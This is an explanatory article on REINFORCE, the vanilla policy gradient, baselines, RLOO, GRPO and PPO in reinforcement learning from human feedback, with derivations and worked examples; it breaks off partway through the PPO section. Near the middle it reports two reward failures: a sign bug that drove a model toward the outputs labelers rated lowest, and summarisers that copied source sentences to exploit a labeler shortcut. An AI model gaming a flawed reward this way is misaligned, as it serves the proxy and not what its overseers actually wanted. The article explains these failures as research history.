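# REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient in reinforcement learning from human feedback

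## How does REINFORCE turn a reward into a weight update?

REINFORCE is a rule for training a system that makes its choices at random. After each choice, the rule adjusts the system's weights to make that choice more or less likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Ronald Williams (1992) described the rule for small networks of units that fire at random in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. The main optimisers for RLHF are now based on REINFORCE, including the best known, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is REINFORCE with additions.

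### The missing gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws a token from those probabilities, and the model continues from there. In RLHF a second network, the reward model, takes the finished text and returns a single score.

Training a neural network usually requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the score. Backpropagation does this by going backwards through a chain of smooth functions, but randomly drawing a token is not a smooth function. A small change in a weight may move the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.61, but the sampled token either stays "yes" or becomes another word, with no slightly different word in between to score.

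Williams considered whether the gradient could be computed through the random draw itself. This works for a unit whose output follows a normal distribution, because the output equals the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, which can be differentiated with respect to the mean and standard deviation. It fails for a unit that outputs 0 or 1, because the derivative of the score with respect to the output need not have any particular relationship to the derivative of the average score with respect to the unit's probability of outputting 1. Sampling a token has the same problem, with many possible outputs instead of two.

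### What RLHF asks the model to maximise

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over actions given a situation. The situation is a prompt $x$. In the simplest formulation, the action is the whole completion $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$ in response to $x$.

RLHF has three steps, the last of which is reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to build InstructGPT. The first step was supervised tuning, in which contractors wrote demonstration answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last step, the language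 model generated completions for 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the reward model scored them, and PPO used the scores to adjust the language model's weights.

The usual way to fit a reward model is to treat the probability that a labeler prefers completion $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to older theories of consumer choice and perception. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well, and the reward has no natural zero.

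The policy does not train on the raw score $r$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the current model is twice as likely as the starting model to write a completion, the penalty lowers that completion's reward by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. Averaged over the current model's completions, the deduction equals $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, hence the name KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for it. The reward model was trained on text from the starting model, so its scores are reliable only for similar text. The penalty also keeps the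 current model's completions varied. In their style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty was needed to keep the writing coherent and on topic.

The goal is then to maximise $J(\theta)$, the average of $R$ over prompts and over the completions that the model samples.

### Williams's rule and why it works

For a single weight $w$, Williams's rule is

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e, \qquad e = \frac{\partial \ln g}{\partial w}$$

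Here $g$ is the probability the unit assigned to the output it produced. The factor $e$, which Williams called the characteristic eligibility, gives the direction and strength of the change to $w$ that would make that output more likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $b$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suspects that the name came before the phrase.

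Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. If every weight has the same learning rate $\alpha$, the average update equals $\alpha$ times that gradient. The proof requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled output, given the weights and the input, and the learning rate not to depend on that output. It places almost no conditions on the reward, which can be random or come from a black box and need not have a derivative.

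The modern derivation takes a few lines. Fix a prompt and write the average reward as a sum over all possible completions, $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$, treating $R(y)$ for now as a fixed number. Its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since there are far too many possible texts. Nor can one estimate it by sampling as it stands, because, as Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, points out, $\nabla \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution and there is nothing to draw from. The way out is an identity from the chain rule. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. Substituting,

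$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The sum is now an average over the model's own completions, so we can estimate it by sampling. We sample a completion, score it, and multiply the score by the gradient of the completion's log-probability. Backpropagation can compute this gradient because the log-probability is a smooth function of the weights. The score is just a number we multiply by, so we don't need to differentiate it. Because the average is over the *current* policy, the samples must come from the current version of the model, which makes the method *on-policy*.

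A baseline $b$ that does not depend on $y$ leaves the average gradient unchanged. It contributes $b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y)$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and this term vanishes. The baseline does change the noise around the average.

In RLHF, the reward contains $\pi_\theta$ in its KL penalty, so it changes with the weights. This adds a second term to the gradient, the average of $\nabla R$. That term equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is zero by the argument just given, so one can treat the penalised reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the penalised objective in this form.

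### A worked example

A simple example is a policy with one weight $w$ and two possible replies, A and B. The probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, the logistic function. Reply A earns a reward of 1 and reply B earns 0. The weight starts at $w = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 1 and the baseline $b$ is 0.

Williams showed that this unit's eligibility is $y - p$, where $y$ is 1 if the unit chose A and 0 if it chose B. If the sampler draws A, the update is $1 \times (1 - 0) \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.5$, which moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 and raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.62. If the sampler draws B, the reward is 0, so the update is 0 and the weight stays at 0.

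Each case has probability one half, so the average update is 0.25. The expected reward is $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0$, and its slope in $w$, the true gradient, is $p(1-p)(1-0) = 0.25$. The average update equals the true gradient, consistent with the theorem, although neither possible update is 0.25.

### From one choice to a whole completion

A completion is a long string of choices, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

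$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient of the response's log-probability is also a sum over its tokens. The choice of prompt and the step that appends each sampled token to the text don't depend on the weights, so they add nothing to the gradient. As Lambert shows, code for REINFORCE only has to add up the token log-probabilities, multiply by the reward minus the baseline, flip the sign, and use automatic differentiation to compute the gradient.

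Williams had already covered this case in 1992, under the name *episodic* REINFORCE. A network runs for $k$ time steps and receives one reward at the end, and each weight then changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b) \sum_{t=1}^{k} e(t)$$

Williams proved that this update also follows the gradient on average. He treated the network at each time step as a separate copy, so that the episode became a single pass through one large network, and applied the first theorem to that network. In practice, the algorithm only has to keep a running total of each weight's eligibilities during the episode and multiply it by the reward at the end. For a language model, the update is the same whether the completion is treated as one action or as an episode of $T$ smaller ones, because the completion's eligibility is the sum of the eligibilities of the $T$ actions.

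The two views separate once rewards can arrive along the way. Williams noted that if a reward depends only on what came before it, there is potentially a better way to hand out credit, and sketched it without working it out. A token cannot influence a reward that came before it, so one can weight each token only by the reward from that point on. This is the *vanilla policy gradient*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

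where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Leaving out the earlier rewards keeps the average the same. Given the text so far those rewards are fixed numbers, and a fixed number times the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to zero, just as a baseline does. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its reinforcement learning tutorial, gives the proof at length.

In RLHF, the change usually affects only the baseline. The reward model scores only finished text, and practitioners normally do not discount later rewards, so $G_t$ is the same final score for every token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) writes the resulting weight on token $t$ as the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, a prediction of that reward from the partial text. REINFORCE would instead subtract one baseline for the whole completion.

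Applying the KL penalty token by token widens the difference between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient. Suppose three tokens have penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and the final score is 1. REINFORCE subtracts all the penalties from the score and gives every token the weight 0.7, before any baseline. The vanilla policy gradient gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, because it leaves out penalties on earlier tokens, which a later token cannot affect. Both methods give the correct gradient on average. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested which of them trains language models better.

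Papers use the names REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient inconsistently, so it is safer to check each paper's formula. The definitions here, REINFORCE for the whole completion and vanilla policy gradient for the token-by-token version, are those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who also write "Vanilla Policy Gradient REINFORCE" as if it were one method. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses "REINFORCE" for a token-by-token method. Lambert counts REINFORCE as one implementation of vanilla policy gradient. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* gives that name to an algorithm with a learned value function and a more elaborate advantage estimate, much of which others would count among PPO's additions.

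### Two things that follow from the formula

The update uses only completions the model sampled. If the model never samples a good answer, no term in the sum raises that answer's probability. Huang and colleagues point out that with no baseline and a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the estimated gradient is exactly zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, observed this in toy puzzle games. They trained small language models from scratch on games in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try another tool. They then trained the models further with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a descendant of REINFORCE that compares several attempts at the same problem. When the games used in the initial training showed the correct switch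 in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. The already small probability of switching fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the models almost never tried the alternative. This failure was partly due to too little training, since 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch when given four to eight times as much.

The restriction applies only to *direct* reinforcement. All of a network's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an update for one text changes the probability of others. In one of these runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general tendency to switch after failures on the other obstacles. Researchers disagree about how far this effect extends in large models.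 *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work on both sides of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly raises the probability of outputs the base model could already produce.

The reward also enters the formula only as a number, so a given value produces the same update whether it is right or wrong. If the rewards in the worked example were swapped, the same arithmetic would move the weight toward B.

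A change to Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both flipped, the model kept writing fluent English while it optimised for the opposite of what the labelers liked. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They were using PPO, but the sign of the reward has the same effect there as in REINFORCE.

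A sign error is easy to spot afterwards, but the same team's summarisation models had a less obvious problem with their reward. The model trained on the most human labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other. Labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. If so, the optimiser worked correctly, but the reward it maximised reflected that shortcut.

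### What Williams could not promise

Following the gradient on average does not guarantee that the learner ends up with a good policy. Williams wrote that REINFORCE had no general convergence theory and that "there need be no such convergence" to a local maximum of expected reward. In one simple case that mathematicians had analysed, a learner with two actions and no baseline always ends up choosing one action permanently, with some chance that it is the worse one. Williams compared this to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can be biased toward one barrier and still end at the other.

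Suppose B earns 0.5 instead of 0 in the worked example. Drawing A still moves the weight by 0.5, but drawing B now moves it by $0.5 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.25$, which raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.56. The average update is still 0.125 in A's favour. But a run of early Bs makes further Bs more likely, and once the policy rarely samples A, it has little chance to learn about it. Subtracting a baseline between the two rewards prevents this particular problem, because drawing B then lowers B's probability.

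Theorists have since analysed simple policies in much more detail, with mixed results. Huang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE can be extremely slow even when the gradients are exact, with no sampling noise, and the starting model needs at most six tries on average to produce an optimal response. In their construction, the expected reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response collapses, and the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the target gets stricter. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this.

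The best reply can become less likely even as the average reward rises. Suppose three replies earn rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, have probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and each have their own weight. The average update to a reply's weight is its probability times the gap between its reward and the mean reward of 0.865. This is 0.027 for the best reply and 0.060 for the runner-up. The runner-up's weight grows faster because the model samples that reply more often, and after a small step the best reply is slightly less likely than before. The theorem covers a worst case for a very simple policy and does not establish how often this happens in real language models.

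Williams also complained that REINFORCE was "generally very slow even when it succeeds", and that the episodic version was slower still. He attributed this to the algorithm "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". When a 500-token completion scores well, the token that settled the answer gets the same multiplier as the other 499, and it takes many more samples to distinguish its effect from theirs.

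## Why is the estimate noisy, and what does a baseline do?

Part of that slowness comes from noise. REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average, but each update uses only a handful of randomly sampled completions, so it can be many times larger than the average or point in the wrong direction.

Suppose we add 10 to both rewards in the worked example with two replies, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10. These rewards would fit human comparisons equally well. The true gradient at $p = 0.5$ is still $p(1-p)(11-10) = 0.25$, but drawing A now moves the weight by $11 \times 0.5 = +5.5$, and drawing B moves it by $10 \times (-0.5) = -5.0$. These updates average 0.25, with a variance of 27.6, compared with 0.06 under the original rewards of 1 and 0. The standard deviation is now 21 times the gradient, so we would have to average 441 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the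 gradient.

If we subtract a baseline of 10.5 from each reward, drawing A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and drawing B gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. Every sample gives the exact gradient, so the variance is zero.

The estimate is noisier for a language model than in this toy example. The gradient of a completion's log-probability is a sum of one random term per token, so its size tends to grow with the completion's length, and any constant left in the reward multiplies the whole sum.

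### Which baselines are safe

The earlier proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged treated $b$ as a fixed number. Practical baselines are themselves random, because they come from earlier rewards or from other completions. The condition that Williams set, independence from the sampled output, covers this case too. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

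$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

with every average taken for a fixed prompt $x$. The second factor is zero by the earlier argument. The token-by-token version works the same way with $s_t$ in place of $x$. A baseline for token $t$ may therefore use the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not token $t$ or anything after it.

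The baseline must not depend on the completion being scored. If it were the completion's own reward, $r - b$ would always be zero and the model would never learn anything. GRPO has a much milder version of this problem because its baseline is the group's mean reward, which includes the completion's own reward.

### The best baseline is usually not the mean reward

The mean reward is in many cases a good approximation to the baseline that minimises variance, but the two aren't equal in general, as some short algebra shows. They are often treated as the same. Lambert, for instance, lists the advantage, which measures reward against expected reward, as giving "the lowest possible theoretical variance".

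For one weight, the update (leaving out the learning rate) is $(r-b)e$, where $e$ is the eligibility. Its variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2 e^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}[r e]\big)^2$$

The second term doesn't contain $b$. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)e^2] = 0$, or

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,e^2]}{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}$$

This is an average of the rewards in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability times $e^2$, so outcomes that would move the weight a lot count for more.

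At $p = 0.5$ both replies have the same $e^2$, so $b^*$ is the mean reward, 10.5. Suppose instead that the model already picks A 90% of the time. The eligibility is $0.1$ for A and $-0.9$ for B, so

$$b^* = \frac{0.9 \times 11 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 10 \times 0.81}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81} = \frac{0.909}{0.09} = 10.1$$

while the mean reward is 10.9. With 10.1 both updates equal the true gradient of 0.09. With 10.9 they are 0.01 and 0.81, which average to 0.09 but have a variance of 0.058. That is still a huge improvement on having no baseline, where the variance is 9.2. So the mean is wrong here in a way that costs little compared with what it saves.

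Williams briefly considered the variance-minimising baseline in 1986, and Peter Dayan tested it in 1990. Williams reported that this baseline is harder to estimate than the mean reward. He added that Dayan's simulations seemed to show slightly faster convergence, but that "a more convincing advantage" had still to be demonstrated.

In a large network, $b^*$ differs from weight to weight. If all weights must share one baseline, the same calculation gives $b^* = \mathbb{E}[r\,\lVert e \rVert^2] / \mathbb{E}[\lVert e \rVert^2]$, where $\lVert e \rVert^2$ is the squared length of the whole gradient vector. This equals the mean reward for the prompt, also called the *value*, exactly when reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes this before calling the value function optimal, and defends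 the assumption on the grounds that PPO and similar algorithms work well with value baselines. That is evidence that the value is a good baseline, but it hardly shows that the correlation is zero. In the two-reply example, the assumption fails unless $p = 0.5$. In a language model, it would fail if, for example, the reward model preferred longer answers, since longer answers tend to have larger gradients.

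### Baselines people use

The baseline that needs the least computation is a moving average of past rewards. Williams used an exponential average, which moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new reward. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a plain average over all of training. Neither needs extra completions or a second network, and neither causes bias, because past rewards don't depend on the current sample. Williams called it an "inescapable conclusion" from experiments that adaptive baselines of this kind can greatly speed up learning. They can also change where learning ends up. When he tested a unit with normally distributed output, using positive rewards and no baseline, the unit's standard deviation could shrink to zero before its mean reached a local maximum of the reward, so it stopped exploring too early.

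A moving average has the weakness of giving every prompt the same baseline. Suppose completions score 0.9 on average for easy prompts and 0.1 for hard ones, and the baseline is 0.5. The update then raises the probability of nearly every answer to an easy prompt, including poor ones, and lowers the probability of nearly every answer to a hard prompt. These effects cancel on average, but they add noise to the gradient estimate.

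According to *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), REINFORCE++ replaces the moving average with the mean reward of the current batch. This baseline is up to date, but it is the same for every prompt. It also includes the completion's own reward, which multiplies the average gradient by $(B-1)/B$ for a batch of $B$ prompts. With 512 prompts, the gradient shrinks by about 0.2%, which is negligible.

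A critic makes a separate prediction for each prompt and each partial completion. If it is used only as a baseline, a bad critic adds noise but no bias, because its prediction uses nothing after the point being evaluated. However, it requires storing and training a second large network.

Gong, Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the baseline. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems, and used a program that checked the final answers in place of a reward model. With one completion per problem and GRPO's update rule, the model averaged 19.2% on seven maths benchmarks with no baseline and 43.1% with the batch mean. The averages were 22.7% and 46.3% under GPG, a simpler variant of GRPO, and 45.8% and 49.5% under GSPO, another variant. This crude baseline therefore raised the average by about 4 to 24 percentage points, depending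 on the rest of the algorithm.

### Using the other completions

The remaining option is to sample several completions for the same prompt and compare them. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) proposed this for models that generate sequences, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* They tested it on the travelling salesman problem, training a network to output short tours of 20 cities. Taking several samples per problem required less data than taking one to reach the same performance. Their later talk, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), credits the formula for this comparison to Mnih and Rezende in 2016.

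The derivation starts from $k$ completions $y_1, \dots, y_k$, sampled independently for one prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$. Each gives its own REINFORCE estimate, and we average them. As the baseline for $y_i$ we use the mean reward of the other $k-1$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The other completions are independent of $y_i$ given the prompt, so the baseline satisfies Williams's condition and every term is unbiased. This estimator is called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). It requires $k$ completions per prompt, and Ahmadian and colleagues list the extra sampling time as a drawback.

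Zhou and colleagues rewrite the same estimate as an average over all pairs of completions, where each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_i - R_j)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

Each pair of completions pushes the probability of the better one up and that of the worse one down, in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards does not change the update, which is what we want because the reward has no natural zero.

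In the earlier two-reply example with rewards of 11 and 10, suppose RLOO uses $k = 2$ and $p = 0.5$. Half the time the model draws the same reply twice and the update is zero. The other half, it draws one of each and the update is 0.5. The average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.06, against 13.8 for two samples with no baseline. The perfect baseline of 10.5 would reduce the variance to zero. RLOO still has some variance because it estimates its baseline from a single other sample.

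### From RLOO to GRPO

Suppose four completions for one prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 3. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.22.

| Reward | Mean of the others | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean (Dr. GRPO) | Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.63 |

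Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the division. Its advantages are the RLOO ones times $3/4$, and this holds for any rewards. The sum of the other rewards is $k\bar R - R_i$, where $\bar R$ is the group mean, so

$$R_i - \frac{k\bar R - R_i}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

The group mean includes the completion's own reward, so it breaks the independence condition. As a result, the average gradient is $(k-1)/k$ times the true one (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*). This changes the length of the step but not its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate corrects it.

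Dividing by the standard deviation rescales each prompt's gradient by a different amount, so no single learning rate can undo it. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The division multiplies a prompt's gradient by 2 when the model succeeds half the time, by 3.3 when it succeeds 90% or 10% of the time, and by 10 at 99% or 1%. GRPO thus shifts weight toward prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, although those prompts start with small gradients. In the two-reply policy with rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient before the division is $p(1-p)$, which is 25 times larger at 50% than at 99%. The division cuts that ratio to 5.

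The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO in effect does gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of on the success rate $p$. Zhou and colleagues credit this result to Davis and Recht (2025).

With a learned reward model's continuous scores, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose completions all score about the same. Two completions with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and +1, as if they had scored 0 and 1. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, the policy trains on noise as strongly as it would on a real difference in quality.

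When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't contribute to the update. At a success rate of 90%, this happens to 43% of groups of eight. It doesn't bias RLOO, because groups with mixed rewards compensate, as in the two-reply example, but it wastes the completions. Such ties are common with right-or-wrong rewards and rare with reward-model scores.

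When all the completions in a group get the same score, the KL penalty can still affect the update, depending on where the method applies it. Lambert explains that RLOO sums the penalty over each completion and subtracts it from the reward before comparing completions, so two completions with equal scores can still get different advantages. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO usually adds it to the loss instead, as a separate term for each token. GRPO's division therefore rescales the reward but not the penalty, so the balance between the two varies from prompt to prompt. Many reasoning projects now drop the KL penalty altogether.

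### Cheaper baselines and better group sizes

BASIS, the method of Gong, Xu and colleagues, is designed to estimate a separate baseline for each prompt from one completion per prompt during training. Before training, it samples several completions per prompt from the starting model and records how often they succeed. These success rates go out of date as the model improves, so at each step BASIS shifts them all upward using a formula with one adjustable setting, chosen to best fit the current batch. It then corrects each predicted rate using the other prompts in the batch. If those prompts score higher than predicted, the baseline for this prompt rises by the same proportion.

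To test the predictions, the team estimated a partly trained 7-billion-parameter maths model's true success rate on each problem from 256 completions. BASIS had a 69% lower squared error than the batch mean, and also a lower squared error than a group mean over eight completions.

They then used it to train Qwen3-4B in the experiment described above. Every method sampled 512 completions per step.

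| Method (GRPO's update rule) | Completions per prompt | Steps | Hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 8 | 300 | 15.5 | 47.1% |
| Batch mean (REINFORCE++) | 1 | 300 | 17.7 | 43.1% |
| BASIS | 1 | 150 | 8.3 | 47.3% |

BASIS took half the time mostly because it was stopped after half as many steps, and the reported hours count only online training, not the sampling of completions beforehand. Whether BASIS does better also depends on the update rule. With GSPO, it reached 48.1%, behind both the group mean (50.2%) and the batch mean (49.5%). On a standard RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, BASIS earned higher training rewards than plain REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ late in training. This test is the closest to RLHF, but higher training rewards don't establish that people would prefer the answers.

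Squared error in predicting the value is also an imperfect measure of a baseline's quality. The team found that the group mean has lower error than RLOO's leave-one-out mean, because it averages one more completion, but the two baselines give the same gradient up to a constant factor.

The other line of work asks how many completions per prompt to sample. An average over pairs, such as the RLOO gradient, is what statisticians call a *U-statistic*, and its error has a known form. Zhou and colleagues used this to show that, as groups grow, the error approaches that of an ideal algorithm that knows each prompt's true value. Gong, Ye and colleagues then wrote out the mean squared error for $B$ prompts with $k$ completions each:

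$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{Bk} + \frac{c_3}{Bk(k-1)}$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain with the true value as baseline, and $c_3$ is the extra noise from estimating that value. On five maths and reasoning tasks, they found $c_3$ to be between 0.91 and 1.01 times $c_2$. If the two are equal, the last two terms add up to $c_2/(B(k-1))$, so $k$ completions per prompt with a leave-one-out baseline are about as noisy as $k-1$ completions with the true value as baseline.

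For a fixed total of $Bk$ completions, a larger group size $k$ means fewer prompts $B$. The error is smallest at $k = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. With the team's estimates from partway through training, this gives a $k$ of about 4 for a toy number-conversion task, 18 for grade-school word problems and 24 for the harder problems used in the BASIS experiment. Gong, Ye and colleagues found that the best group size also shifts during training, and built a method that re-estimates it about every 50 steps. Zhou and colleagues had argued that it depends only on the data and the model's architecture, and so would not need retuning for a longer run.

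The adaptive method raised training time by 7–10%. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 45.1% on ten maths benchmarks, against 44.5% for the best fixed group size. That 0.6-point gap is weak evidence, because fixed groups of 16, 32 and 64 scored 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5%. Nothing in the formula explains the dip at 32, so the variation between runs is probably larger than the gain. The smaller tasks provide better evidence, because the team averaged five runs, and the adaptive method was generally ahead on them. The formula omits the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, so it describes RLOO more closely than GRPO as DeepSeek published it.

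## What does PPO add to the vanilla policy gradient?

The vanilla policy gradient weights each token by the reward that follows it minus a baseline, and PPO keeps this structure. Most of PPO's additions address two practical problems: the weights are noisy, and completions take so long to generate that discarding them after one update is wasteful.

### A critic that does more than set the baseline

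PPO's baseline is a critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ of the reward to come. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions. Besides serving as a baseline, these predictions can stand in for rewards that have not arrived yet. The change in the prediction after a token is an immediate estimate of how much that token helped:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

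After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so $V(s_{T+1}) = 0$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these differences into one estimate of the advantage, usually called GAE:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The full formula also discounts later rewards, which RLHF normally does not do.

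Suppose a completion has three tokens and receives a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.5 before the third. The differences between successive values, ending with the reward, are $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$ and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

| $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
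| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, as in the vanilla policy gradient with a critic as its baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, the update makes the second token less likely because the critic's prediction fell after it, even though the completion did well.

Suppose the critic is wrong about the first token, and completions that start this way earn 0.3 on average instead of the predicted 0.6. If the prediction of 0.4 before the token was right, the token's true advantage is −0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is +0.2 every time the model writes this token, and collecting more samples doesn't help unless the critic improves. With $\lambda = 1$, and rewards of either 1 or 0, the estimate is 0.6 in 30% of completions and −0.4 in the other 70%. These average to the correct −0.1, but each estimate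 is far off. So a low $\lambda$ reduces noise but adds bias from the critic's errors. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues considered bias "more pernicious", since it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that value, the last difference, the only one that contains the reward model's score, has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, for a token 100 places earlier. The early tokens of a long answer therefore get nearly all their credit from the critic's predictions.

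### Several updates from one batch

The policy gradient requires completions from the current policy, but after one update the batch comes from the previous policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wrote in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that taking further steps on the same data often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

PPO's correction is a probability ratio for each token,

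$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. Multiplying by such a ratio is called *importance sampling*, and it turns an average over one distribution into an average over another.

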